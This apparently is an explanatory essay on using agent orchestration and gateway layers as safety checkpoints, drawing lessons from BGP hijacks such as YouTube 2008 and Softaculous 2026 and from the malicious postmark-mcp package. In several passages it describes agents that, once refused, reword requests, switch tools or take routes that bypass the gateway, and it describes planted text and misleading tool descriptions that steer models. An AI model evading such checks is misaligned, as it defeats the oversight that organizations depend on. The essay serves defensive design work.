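# Agent orchestration and routing layers as points of safety control: what internet routing security shows

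## How internet traffic and agent tasks are routed

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching, calling other software, editing files and sending messages. Larger tasks often go to several agents at once, and software called the routing layer decides which agent, model or tool receives each request. Because requests already pass through the routing layer, it is an obvious place for a safety checkpoint, where software compares each request with a set of rules and blocks those that break them. Such a checkpoint works only if many conditions are met.

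The internet's routing layer is much older than the one for agents. Separately owned networks exchange information about where traffic can go using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which engineers first described in 1989. Since then, network operators have dealt with false claims, honest mistakes, partial fixes and neighboring operators who saw no reason to cooperate. Only some of that experience applies to agents, and working out which parts do requires an understanding of both systems.

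### How networks learn where to send traffic

The internet is a collection of separately managed networks, each called an autonomous system, or AS. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the current specification of BGP, gives the classic definition of an AS as "a set of routers under a single technical administration". A router is a machine that receives packets, the small units into which computers split data, and sends each one onward. An AS can belong to an internet provider, a university, a bank or a cloud company, and each has a number. Amazon, for instance, runs AS16509. However complicated an AS is inside, it presents its neighbors with one consistent account of the destinations it can reach.

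Those destinations are blocks of addresses. A block that a network announces as a unit is called a prefix, and the number after the slash in a prefix is the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. A larger number means a smaller, more specific block. An address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing schemes, has 32 bits, so a /24 leaves 8 bits free and holds 2⁸ = 256 addresses. A /22 leaves 10 bits free and holds 1,024 addresses, so it contains four /24s.

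Network operators use BGP to announce their own address space and learn about everyone else's, according to *BGP in review for 2025* (2026) from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. For example, a hypothetical university runs AS64500, holds the prefix 203.0.112.0/22, and announces this block to its neighbor, AS64501. AS64501 stores the announcement. If it uses the route, it adds its own number to the front of the route's list of networks, called the AS path, and announces the route to its neighbors, including AS64502. AS64502 can then reach the university through AS64501. A network rejects any route whose AS path already contains its own number, which prevents loops, and it chooses the shorter path when all else is equal. If the university loses its connection, it withdraws the route, and the withdrawal spreads from neighbor to neighbor in the same way.

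In *A Day in the Life of BGP*, Huston (2025) followed a single BGP connection at the edge of the internet through an ordinary Thursday in May 2025. The router received 722,489 IPv4 updates in 24 hours, about eight a second, although roughly four-fifths of all IPv4 prefixes produced no update. Paths averaged only 3.4 networks, not counting the repeated numbers that operators add to make a route look longer. They were short because most networks sit within two steps of a dense common core.

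Each network builds its own routing table from the routes its neighbors announce, and its operator decides by local policy which routes to use and which to pass on. No central router works out the best routes for everyone. Two networks will usually hold different paths to the same destination, and their tables may not list the same destinations. Huston found a spread of about 50,000 IPv4 routes between the tables of the networks that report to public monitoring projects. The weekly count of 17 October 2026, posted to RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, listed 79,532 autonomous systems and 1,083,516 IPv4 routes, as seen from a router in Japan. Of those systems, 68,356 only announced their own addresses, and the other 11,176 also carried traffic for others.

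Routers also prefer more specific routes, however long their paths. If a router holds one route for a /22 and another for a /24 inside it, packets for addresses in the /24 follow the /24 route. Operators use this rule to steer traffic. For example, a university with two connections can announce its /22 over both and one /24 over only the second, which pulls part of its incoming traffic onto that line. More specific prefixes made up 52% of the IPv4 routes that Huston counted, which he reads as a measure of how heavily operators use BGP to steer traffic. The rule also creates a serious security problem because it applies regardless of which network announces the route. A false announcement of a /24 inside another network's /22, known as a hijack, will draw traffic away from the rightful holder.

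### Customers, providers and peers

Payment arrangements determine much of the routing information that networks share. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers exchange traffic directly, usually without payment. *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues), an internet standard, sets out the rules for passing on routes in these relationships. A provider may send its customers any route it has. A network may send its providers and peers only its own routes and those it learned from its customers.

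A network that announces a route is offering to carry packets to that destination. A provider makes this offer for its customers' addresses because the customers pay for it. A small company with two providers has no such reason to tell the first provider about routes it learned from the second. If it did, the two large networks might start sending each other traffic through the small company's lines. Nobody pays the company to carry that traffic, and its lines may not have the capacity. This mistake, in which a real route is passed to a network that should not have received it, is called a route leak.

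*BGP Role model*, written by Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang for the network company Cloudflare, calls paths that obey the rules "valley-free". Announcements climb from customer to provider, may cross between peers, and then only descend from provider to customer. A leaked route goes down and then up again. The paper adds that each network has historically had to enforce the rules itself, with complex filters that are easy to get wrong. BGP in its basic form carries no information about which networks are customers of which. For most of BGP's history, the rules that keep traffic on sensible paths were a convention among operators, and the protocol would carry a route that broke them as readily as a proper one.

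### One task, from request to booking

Agent routing is easier to understand through a single task. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to arrange a two-day trip to Lisbon in March, staying near a client's office, for under 900 euros.

The request reaches an orchestrator, the program or model that splits a task into parts and assigns them to agents. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes its planning unit, which works out the steps and their order, and its policy unit, which attaches the organization's constraints. For the trip, the plan might be to check the calendar, find flights, find a hotel and then pay, and the constraints might be economy class and a manager's approval above a certain sum. In this arrangement, only the orchestrator has access to both the whole goal and the results of every step. This matters for safety because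 a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the employee never asked for.

Each agent needs a language model, and a model router chooses which model to use, or which host of a given model. The hosts are inference providers, companies that run models and answer requests sent to them. In one setup guide for the open-source gateway agentgateway, a single entry point routes requests to models from xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The router typically receives a single prompt without the agent's wider plan. It can send a question about flight times to a cheap, fast model and a comparison of awkward connections to a stronger one. Operators mostly make this choice on price, speed and availability. The choice also affects safety, because models differ in what they will refuse and the router determines which model's refusals apply.

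The flight agent now wants to query an airline search service. Its call goes to a gateway, a proxy between agents and whatever they call, which can allow, alter or refuse each request. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* gives the order of events for an outgoing call in the company's own product:

1. The gateway intercepts the call, which carries the identity that the platform assigned to the agent.
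2. An access check looks for a policy that allows this agent to reach this destination.
3. The gateway looks the destination up in a registry of approved agents and tools. An unregistered destination needs a policy of its own, and without a matching policy the gateway refuses the call.
4. Optional filters read the contents. They look for leaks of sensitive data and for prompt injection, meaning text planted to make a model follow an outsider's instructions, and they can test the call against rules that an administrator has written in ordinary language.
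5. If nothing has objected, the gateway forwards the call.

The gateway identifies the caller and the destination, inspects the call's contents if the administrator wants it to, and then allows or blocks the call. The employee's original request is checked less thoroughly on its way in, because for incoming traffic Google Cloud offers the content filters but not the registry or these access policies.

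The call uses the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. Before MCP, each pairing of an agent and a tool might need its own way of communicating, but MCP gives them all a common format. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and each call contains the tool's name and the details of the request, in this case Lisbon, the travel dates and one passenger. Because the tool's name is always in the same place, an administrator can set the gateway to let the flight agent search for fares but not buy tickets. The search service receives the call and determines the response. It doesn't need the reason for the trip and usually doesn't receive it.

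The hotel chain has its own agent, which the company's hotel agent contacts using Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that lets agents find one another, delegate work and negotiate. Adimulam and colleagues distinguish A2A, which is for collaboration between agents, from MCP, which gives agents access to tools. An A2A message requests an outcome, such as a room for two nights below a given price, and the receiving agent decides how to achieve it. That agent may have its own orchestrator, models and tools. The company's gateway can inspect the outgoing message and the reply, but not the work done in between. At least in Google's product, the gateway can carry A2A traffic, but its access rules can use individual message fields only from MCP. A2A messages also need not pass through a central point. Adimulam and colleagues describe agents exchanging them either directly or through the orchestrator.

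Orchestrator, model router and gateway are roles, and one product can fill several. *Designing agentgateway* (2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body that also looks after MCP, presents agentgateway as a single layer for MCP, A2A, model and ordinary web-service traffic. The project's announcement (agentgateway, 2026) lists access policies for individual tools, routing by content, guards on prompts, rate limits and budgets among the software's functions, so one piece of software already handles both safety rules and cost control.

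### What a checkpoint has to satisfy

People have been trying to build trustworthy checkpoints inside computers for more than fifty years. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, so it commissioned a study of how to keep each person within their clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) focused on the threat from a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run his own programs. External defenses can't stop such a user, so the study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. The list can be drawn as a table, with users and their programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. An agent gateway's access rules have the same structure, with agents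 down the side and tools along the top.

Anderson attached three requirements, without which the mechanism could not count as secure.

The check must always be invoked, a property now called complete mediation. Anderson reasoned that if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet its standards themselves. A checkpoint that traffic cannot practically avoid is a chokepoint. If an agent can reach a payment service without going through the gateway, safety depends on the agent itself, including its language model.

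The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought this obvious, since a mechanism that someone can alter offers no assurance. In a routing layer, the requirement covers the software, its configuration and its credentials. An orchestrator that is a language model is harder to make tamper-proof, because text it reads while working may change what it does.

The reference validation mechanism must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) equates this with being capable of proof. Anderson did not consider attacking the system a substitute, because a team that fails to break in has shown only that the state of the system is unknown. An access table can be small enough to meet this requirement, but a filter that interprets ordinary language probably fits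 it worst of anything in the routing layer.

To show that these demands mattered in practice, Anderson applied them to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for essential jobs such as input and output, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson pointed to the number of successful break-ins.

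In describing the reference monitor, Anderson also assumed that the system had positively identified every user and that the lines between users and the machine were protected. It was reasonable to leave both tasks to others on a single guarded computer. But establishing who sent a message and what happened to it on the way is a large part of the problem among agents that belong to different companies, as it is among networks.

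These requirements are the test for the routing layer. The internet's experience adds two more, which did not arise for a single Air Force computer. Enough parties have to adopt the checkpoint for it to matter, and someone has to be able to penalize those who break the rules.

### Where the two systems differ

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, compare agent protocols with the internet's basic protocols and find the comparison useful but imperfect. Both let different systems work together through a common format, and both spread because joining is useful, though no one can require it. They also note that the internet's protocols were developed over decades with public money, while companies produced the agent protocols in months. The differences between BGP and an agent gateway bear more directly on control.

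The most basic difference is ownership. BGP joins almost 80,000 networks, none of which controls the rest, while an agent gateway often serves one firm. Google's gateway lets the firm's administrator block every connection that isn't allowed by a policy, for up to 5,000 registered resources per gateway, without anyone else's agreement. No one could impose such a rule on the whole internet. This is an advantage for agents, but it ends at the company's boundary. When the trip request passes to the hotel chain's agent, the two firms are in much the same position as two neighboring networks. Each can refuse the other's messages but can't inspect what the other does with them.

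Parts of the internet are also centralized. Huston (2026) observes in *BGP in 2025* that much of the long-haul traffic has moved onto privately operated cloud platforms and that the shared public system is in relative decline. One company sets the rules inside such a platform, as it does inside its own agent gateway. The harder lessons of BGP concern interactions between networks with different owners, so they apply most closely to agents when tasks pass between organizations.

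The two systems also evaluate different things. A BGP router evaluates a network's claim that it can deliver packets to a particular block of addresses. The packets travel separately, and under the forwarding model that BGP supports, a router sends each one on "based solely on the destination address" (Rekhter and colleagues). That limits the rules an operator can express. One network cannot use BGP to hand traffic to a neighbor and have it travel onward by a different route from the neighbor's own traffic to the same place, and a BGP rule cannot depend on a packet's contents. An agent gateway is in the path of the request, so it can decrypt the connection, read the prompt or tool call, and refuse the request because of what it contains.

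This gives the gateway more power but makes its decisions much harder. Whether AS64500 may announce a certain prefix has a definite answer that someone can write down in advance, but whether a message to a hotel reveals too much about a confidential client meeting depends on the client, the meeting and the reader. The access table can settle whether an agent may call a tool, which resembles the routing question. The rest requires judgment, so the gateway may block acceptable messages or allow ones that reveal too much.

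Packets and agents differ in what happens after a refusal. When a network link fails, BGP usually settles on another path within minutes at most, but the packet plays no part in choosing it. If a router drops a packet and the sender's computer transmits it again, it sends the same data to the same address. An agent has a goal and a record of what it has tried, so it can use a refusal to choose its next step, which may be a different tool, a different wording, or a request to another agent with wider permissions. An agent with no malicious intent may do this. For example, if it still has to make a booking but cannot use the approved travel service, it may look for a website that will take the order.

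In this respect an agent is closer to Anderson's malicious user than to a packet. It is already inside the system, has legitimate access to something, and can often write and run code. In his second volume, Anderson considers giving such a user weaker tools, such as a system that accepts only fixed transactions, and concludes that this reduces the threat without removing it, since the user can still probe for flaws. An internet filter can be useful despite its gaps because most of the traffic that might slip through them is not designed to find them, but an agent gateway cannot rely on agents not searching for gaps.

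## What happens when networks believe false claims

Internet routing often fails without anyone looking for gaps to exploit. A network announces addresses it doesn't hold, its neighbors accept the announcement and pass it on, and traffic goes to the wrong place. Basic BGP has no check to stop this. Few people worried about such things when the internet was a small community of academics. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the internet's basic protocols also gave a computer no way to verify the source address on a packet it received.

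### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and disrupted it around the world. *YouTube Hijacking*, by RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs the event from routes that networks reported to the registry's collectors.

YouTube's network, AS36561, was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, which covers the addresses from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. The website used three of those addresses. At 18:47 UTC Pakistan Telecom, AS17557, started announcing 208.65.153.0/24, the quarter of YouTube's block that contained all three.

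An operator can block a website by giving its own routers a dead-end route for the site's addresses. This doesn't affect users in other countries as long as the route stays inside the operator's network. Pakistan Telecom announced its route to PCCW Global, one of its providers, and PCCW passed it on to the rest of the internet. In RIPE NCC's data, the false route reached its widest spread within two minutes.

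Suppose a router in Amsterdam then received a packet for 208.65.153.238. Two routes in its table matched the address, YouTube's on the first 22 bits and Pakistan Telecom's on the first 24. The router chose the longer match and sent the packet toward Pakistan. YouTube's /22 route stayed in place throughout, with almost no change in its connections. No other route was as specific as the false one because nobody had announced that /24 before.

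YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. At 20:07 it announced the same /24, so routers had two routes to an identical prefix and fell back on other rules, such as preferring the shorter path. Some kept sending traffic to Pakistan. Eleven minutes later YouTube announced the two /25s that make up the /24, and any router that received them would send the traffic to YouTube. But many networks discard prefixes smaller than a /24 to keep their tables manageable. RIPE NCC later counted 105 reporting networks that carried the /24 and only 21 that carried the /25 it looked up.

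At 20:51 the Pakistani route appeared with an extra copy of the number 17557, which lengthened its path by one. RIPE NCC's network switched to YouTube a minute later. The extra copy probably broke a tie, because the shorter of the two false paths that network had seen and the path to YouTube each passed through four networks, counting RIPE NCC's. At 21:01 PCCW withdrew every prefix that Pakistan Telecom originated but still carried routes from other Pakistani networks reached through Pakistan Telecom. The false announcement had lasted two hours and 14 minutes.

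Shahzada Alam Malik, head of the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, denied any intent to harm YouTube abroad. "We are not hackers. Why would we do that?" he told Associated Press Television News, as quoted in Renesys' *YouTube Hijacked* (2008). Network operators mostly agreed. One contributor to NANOG's *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008), a discussion on the North American operators' mailing list, suspected that poor filters on both sides had allowed Pakistan Telecom to announce the route and its providers to accept it.

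PCCW was in the best position to prevent the spread. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls the underlying problem "transitive trust". PCCW trusted its customer, Pakistan Telecom, and other networks trusted PCCW, so they ended up trusting Pakistan Telecom too. A provider can list the prefixes each customer may announce and refuse the rest. Networks further away find this much harder, because they have no contract with the customer and often don't know which addresses it holds.

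### Two more accidents

*A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, published by the Latin American registry LACNIC, divides false announcements into two kinds. In a mis-origination, a network presents itself as the origin of addresses it doesn't control. In a path error, a network wrongly inserts itself into the route to someone else's addresses. The two errors need different defenses, whatever the motive. That makes this division more practical than the terms "hijack" and "leak", which suggest a culprit or a mistake but don't reliably indicate which part of an announcement was false.

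The best-known early mis-origination happened on 25 April 1997. A router at a small American provider, AS7007, took routes for much of the internet, broke them into /24s and announced them as its own. These were more specific than the genuine routes, so traffic from across the internet went to a network that could not carry it. Staff disconnected the router fairly quickly, but its false routes remained in other networks for hours. A filter at the provider's upstream connection, or a limit on the number of routes it could announce, would have contained the mistake. Renesys, a firm that measured internet routing, listed later accidents of the same type at the Turkish network TTNet and the New York utility Con Edison.

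Verizon's part in the leak of 24 June 2019 was closer to PCCW's in 2008. DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, used software that split other networks' routes into more specific ones to steer its own traffic. These routes were meant for internal use, but they reached a DQE customer, the metals company Allegheny Technologies, which passed them on to Verizon, another of its providers. Verizon accepted the routes and announced them widely, which directed traffic for large parts of the internet through Allegheny's connection for about two hours. At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic.

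The leaked paths still ended in the correct origin, so this was a path error. Verizon could have stopped it by limiting the number of routes it accepted from this customer, or by accepting only the customer's own prefixes. Route origin validation (ROV) would also have kept the leaked pieces of Cloudflare's address blocks out of Verizon's network. ROV rejects announcements that conflict with a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a signed record that names the AS allowed to originate a prefix and can also set the smallest block that the AS may announce. Cloudflare had published ROAs, and the leaked pieces were smaller than they allowed.

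ROV has since proved useful against accidents like Pakistan's. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, says it helped in June 2026, when a block on Telegram in India also produced false routes. Madory describes such cases as both intentional and accidental, because the operator means to block a service at home but not elsewhere.

### From accident to theft

On 24 April 2018, thieves used the YouTube pattern on purpose. For about two hours, eNet, a network in Ohio, announced five /24 address blocks that belonged to Amazon. The blocks contained servers for Route 53, Amazon's domain name system (DNS) service, which translates website names into addresses. The thieves' servers answered in place of Amazon's and directed people trying to reach MyEtherWallet, a cryptocurrency wallet site, to a fake copy. Browsers displayed a warning because the copy lacked a valid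 certificate, but some people clicked past it and logged in, and the thieves took about $150,000.

eNet appeared as the origin under its own number. With a ROA for Amazon's block, any network practicing ROV would have rejected the announcement, and a customer or peer filter could have caught it too. The certificate warning was a separate line of defense and it worked, in that it correctly reported a problem. It failed to stop the theft because users could ignore it. The Internet Society's *KlaySwap* cites the case as a precedent for a later hijack of a South Korean cryptocurrency service, and APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) describes another, against the Celer Bridge currency service in August 2022, which cost about $235,000.

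Bitcoin miners had even less protection in November 2026. Miners are machines that compete to find valid blocks of transactions, and most join a pool, which hands out work and shares the rewards. Braiins, a company that runs such a pool, reports in *SECURITY ALERT* that an attacker diverted miners to an impostor pool in 19 episodes between 7 and 12 November, mostly in Brazil and Argentina. Four larger episodes followed on 20 November, mostly in Europe, each affecting between 1,050 and 1,600 mining sites. Episodes in the campaign lasted from 90 seconds to three hours.

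The miners kept running at full speed and connected to the same name and address as before. The only sign of a problem was on the real pool's dashboard, where their contribution fell to zero. Their older protocol, Stratum V1, sends everything in plain text and gives miners no way to verify who is answering. In one documented episode, the impostor passed the miners work from another public pool and collected the reward through its own account there, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Биткоин-майнеров обокрали, даже не взламывая их оборудование*.

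EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) reports that the attack diverted about one in 550 of the world's mining attempts at its peak. EconoTimes puts the diverted rewards below $17,000, but Antipov writes that Braiins gave no figure for losses. An attacker had already used the technique to earn about $83,000 in 2014, when, Sophos reports, users of cryptocurrency forums noticed that their machines were receiving work but no rewards. Braiins admits that for years the industry treated the risk as rare enough to tolerate.

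In one episode the attacker announced 256 addresses out of a block of 4,096 and named the real holder as the origin. Antipov reports that this got past monitoring systems that checked only the origin, but some internet providers still rejected the false routes using the signed-record system. Presumably the holder's ROA did not permit a block that small. A provider cut off the announcing network on the evening of 20 November, but two days later Braiins still saw similar announcements aimed at other pools' address ranges.

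Braiins recommends that miners authenticate the pool, either with the newer Stratum V2 or with TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. With TLS, the miner must also check the pool's certificate. Of the seven versions of mining software that Braiins tested, two popular ones accepted invalid certificates. With authentication, the miner would have refused to work for the server at the end of the false route, although authentication wouldn't have corrected the route itself. The Softaculous attack, less than three months earlier, had shown that a certificate check can fail even when the software performs it correctly.

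### How a false route produced a valid certificate

Softaculous makes software for web-hosting companies, including Virtualizor, which manages virtual machines. It rented servers from Hetzner, a German hosting company that normally announced their addresses as part of one large block, 162.55.0.0/16. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August 2026, a smaller block within it, 162.55.80.0/24, appeared in the global routing table. The announcement probably came from another hosting company, NexonHost. Madory suspects that NexonHost either suffered a break-in or had a customer who exploited its weak security.

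The attacker put Hetzner's network number at the end of the path, so Hetzner looked like the origin, as its ROA required. The ROA also allowed any block size from a /16 down to a /24, so the false route for a /24 matched it even though Hetzner was not announcing that /24 itself. Networks practicing ROV therefore treated the false route as valid. A 2026 campaign against Chinese carriers also used forged paths.

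TLS should have protected Softaculous's customers at this point. When software connects to a secure site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that binds the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. This check is usually automated, with the authority contacting the site over the internet and looking for an agreed response. Let's Encrypt's request followed the false route to the attacker's server, which gave the right response, so Let's Encrypt issued a genuine certificate covering 26 Softaculous names.

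Let's Encrypt checks control of a domain from several places around the world and requires most of them to agree, so a hijack that reaches only one region should produce conflicting answers. This defense failed because the false /24 route spread almost everywhere, with no legitimate /24 to compete with it. The checks all reached the attacker and therefore agreed.

From then on, diverted customers saw no warning. Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026) confirms that some Virtualizor installations requested an update during the hijack and received a malicious one. Their update software did not yet verify package signatures, so it had no other way to detect the malicious update. Softaculous believes that only a handful of servers were affected, but it can't list them all because the requests went to the attacker and don't appear in its own logs. On a RIPE mailing list (2026), one operator wondered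 what the attacker would gain from so much work. Another expected trouble for small hosting companies and their customers, since Virtualizor runs the machines those customers rent.

The false route was active for about 22 of the next 33 hours. At its height, around 72% of the 368 networks that report to RIPE NCC's collectors were sending traffic toward the attacker. The route kept appearing and disappearing, so many providers suppressed it as unstable, which happened to limit the damage. After nearly 12 hours and repeated requests from Softaculous, Hetzner announced the /24 itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes. Hetzner withdrew its announcement that afternoon. The false route returned in the evening and lasted until Hetzner stepped in again the next morning.

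Madory argues that a stricter ROA, matching the block Hetzner announced, would have greatly reduced the spread of the false route. Let's Encrypt's checks might then have disagreed, which would have denied the attacker a certificate. He also thinks monitoring could have caught the new route, because nearly every observer saw a little-known hosting company as the only way to reach part of Hetzner's network.

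Signed updates look like a stronger protection than TLS for Virtualizor itself. An installation that already held Softaculous's public key could have rejected a package Softaculous had not signed, even with both the route and the TLS certificate compromised. TLS protected against false routes less than it appeared to, because its certificates were issued using the same routing system. Signed updates would not have helped customers who typed a password into a fake billing page.

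### When tools describe themselves

AI agents also rely on what tools and other agents claim about themselves. An MCP server provides a name and a written description for each of its tools, and an agent that uses A2A can publish a card listing its skills. The calling model reads these texts and chooses whatever seems to suit the task. A tool's description usually comes from someone who wants the tool to be used, and many of these people are unknown to the caller. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

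An honest description can still cause errors. For the Lisbon trip, a tool described as "books business hotels in Portugal" may look like a better match than one described as "books hotels", much as a router prefers a /24 route to a less specific /22. If the first tool's owner has stopped updating its prices, the agent will choose the wrong tool. Descriptions can also be deliberately misleading, for example by claiming another company's name or leaving out part of what a tool does.

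The Postmark case in September 2025 combined the last two. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Someone unconnected with it published postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through Postmark, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The first 15 versions did what developers expected. The next one also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address outside the user's organization. Koi Security, the firm that found the change, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that some 300 organizations were using the package. The publisher removed it from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies that people had already installed.

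The package's name misled the developers who installed it. The attack didn't depend on misleading the model: the model used the tool to send an email, and the email arrived. A gateway between the agent and the tool would not have detected the problem, because the agent's request was ordinary and the package added the hidden recipient afterward. Verifying the publisher before installation would have exposed the false name, and checking the package's outgoing traffic could have caught the extra recipient.

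The false name is the closest parallel to routing. Postmark could have declared who was allowed to publish under its name, just as the holder of a prefix can declare who may originate it. But the claim "this tool sends email" was true but incomplete, and no register of names could show that something was missing.

False tool descriptions also have less predictable and potentially wider effects on callers than false routes have on routers. A router applies a fixed rule and, given the same table, always chooses the /24, so engineers can work out in advance where the traffic will go. A model's choice depends on the wording, the task and the other tools on offer, and a description that misleads one model may not mislead another. A model may also detect that a claim is implausible, which BGP's route selection cannot do. A false route for 208.65.153.0/24 can attract only packets for those 256 addresses,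 but a model reads a tool's description alongside its other instructions, so the text may affect how it uses unrelated tools.

The fixed rule also made recovery easier. YouTube could regain traffic by announcing two /25s, because every router that accepted them had to follow them. An impersonated company can publish a more accurate description of its tool, but a model may still choose the impostor's tool.

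## Making every agent action pass through a gateway

A gateway between the agent and its tools can block a call to an impostor's tool, even when the tool's description has misled the model into choosing it. This protection depends on Anderson's first requirement, complete mediation, because a gateway can block only the calls that reach it. An agent whose call has just been refused may try a route that bypasses the gateway.

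### From interception to log entry

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a sidecar, a separate program that runs alongside the agent and handles every request it makes. A central service, the control plane, holds the company's rules and sends them to the sidecars, but does not help decide individual requests. Agents cannot access the control plane, so a manipulated agent cannot relax its own rules. The paper presents this as a reference design and reports no tests of it.

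Suppose the hotel agent from the Lisbon example tries to book a room for 310 euros. Its call contains the employee's name, the dates and a payment reference. It also contains the name of a confidential client, because the agent copied more of the calendar entry than the hotel needs.

The sidecar intercepts the call and identifies the agent that sent it. A classifier then sorts the request by type of action, sensitivity of the data and level of risk. A rules engine handles questions that a fixed rule can answer, such as whether this agent may use this booking tool. If the answer depends on the purpose of the request, the request goes to a second engine that interprets the context.

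Fixed rules work only if the same action looks the same every time. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that converts each request into a standard form before applying the rules. If one agent asks to "book" a room and another asks to "reserve" it, with the details in a different order, both requests get the same decision. The system also discards the agent's explanation of why it wants the room, so a persuasive explanation cannot change the result.

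The sidecar now has four options. It can allow the booking unchanged, or redact the client's name and forward the rest, which is the best choice here. It would deny a booking on an unapproved website, and it would hold one that exceeded the employee's price limit for a manager to decide.

An approval can go out of date while the call waits. When the manager answers, Fatmi's system therefore adds the answer to the information it holds and evaluates the call again, in case someone else has spent the budget in the meantime. A retry after a failed booking needs a new decision for the same reason. If the system cannot reach a decision because a rule is missing or a check has timed out, it refuses the call.

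An approved call still needs a credential, such as a key that the hotel chain issued to the company. Fatmi suggests issuing credentials only after approval and limiting each one to the approved action. In a stricter arrangement, the gateway adds the key as it forwards the call, so the agent never holds it. An agent that held the key could use it over any connection it found. A component of Google Cloud's product manages the exchange of credentials between agents and tools, but the company does not promise in its overview that agents never hold them.

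Finally, the gateway logs the decision. Fatmi's log entries identify the action, the version of the rules, the state of the system and the outcome. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone later removes or alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. An investigator can run an old request against new rules to see whether they would have stopped it, without booking the room again.

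Fixed rules add little delay. On a single workstation, Fatmi's system took a median of 2.2 milliseconds to reach and record a decision. Review by further language models is much slower, so a classifier is useful for deciding when to use it. In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) tested their AgentRunner system on 537 tasks from a commercial platform that chain businesses use to manage their locations. Tasks took an average of 42.1 seconds when all of them received full review, and 22.4 seconds when the system kept the heaviest review for the riskiest tasks. This selective review also cut the cost by more than half. The share of tasks completed successfully rose from 85.2% to 88.9%, partly because fewer simple tasks timed out.

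### Precedents from company networks

Tran and colleagues draw on two designs for company networks, SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007). Before SANE, a company might control access with a mixture of firewalls, access lists and address-translating devices. SANE replaced these with a single layer. A central server held rules such as "host A can reach service B" and made every access decision. When it approved a connection, it issued a capability, a permission token that the sender could not forge. The network's switches only had to enforce it.

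Ethane extended central control to rules for the whole network. Its controller managed simple switches, an approach that laid the foundation for software-defined networking. According to Tran and colleagues, Ethane mainly argued that network rules work only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces them. In the agent design, the control plane replaces the central server and the sidecars replace the switches. SANE's server decided on access itself, whereas each sidecar decides locally using rules it already holds.

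SANE and Ethane suited networks with a single owner, who could replace the switches and make every computer use them. A company has similar power over its own agents, so SANE and Ethane are closer precedents than BGP for a gateway inside one company.

They are incomplete precedents, because a rule about destinations can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sending the wrong data, or too much data, to an approved one. Tran and colleagues therefore want each capability to name the type of data and the purpose as well as the destination. For this one task, the hotel agent might be allowed to send a guest's name and dates to one hotel chain to make a booking. The researchers leave open how detailed such permissions should be.

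### Why the agent cannot be its own checkpoint

Putting the check in the network seems to contradict the end-to-end argument, a well-known principle of internet design that Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out in 1984. People often shorten it to "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues state it more exactly, saying that a function belongs at the endpoints if only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. Signed software updates, which Virtualizor lacked, are an example, because the computer installing an update can check its signature but the routers in between cannot.

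For an agent's outgoing requests, the endpoint is the agent itself. If planted text has manipulated the model, the same model would have to notice the manipulation and block the resulting leak. Tran and colleagues conclude that it cannot do so reliably, so the check belongs outside the agent. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of 24 sources, offers some support for this. It cites research showing that a model's refusal in text does not reliably carry over to its tool calls.

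This is a good argument for a check outside the agent, but Tran and colleagues overstate it when they write that central control "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere". Their own list of limitations contradicts this. The sidecar gets some of its context from the agent, so an attacker who manipulates the agent may also mislead the sidecar. The sidecar also cannot control what an outside service does with data it has received, a limit similar to the one in the postmark-mcp case. Incoming messages are even harder to check, because a malicious sender can avoid channels that the sidecar can inspect and falsify the information the sidecar needs.

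### Planning an action and carrying it out

Fatmi argues that an orchestrator cannot guarantee that every action is authorized, because agents carry out the plan it produces. An agent may retry a failed step, use a tool outside the plan, or continue with an old plan after losing contact. The orchestrator has no chance to refuse these actions. Fatmi therefore puts the check at the last point before an action takes effect, where the tool accepts only requests with a valid permit.

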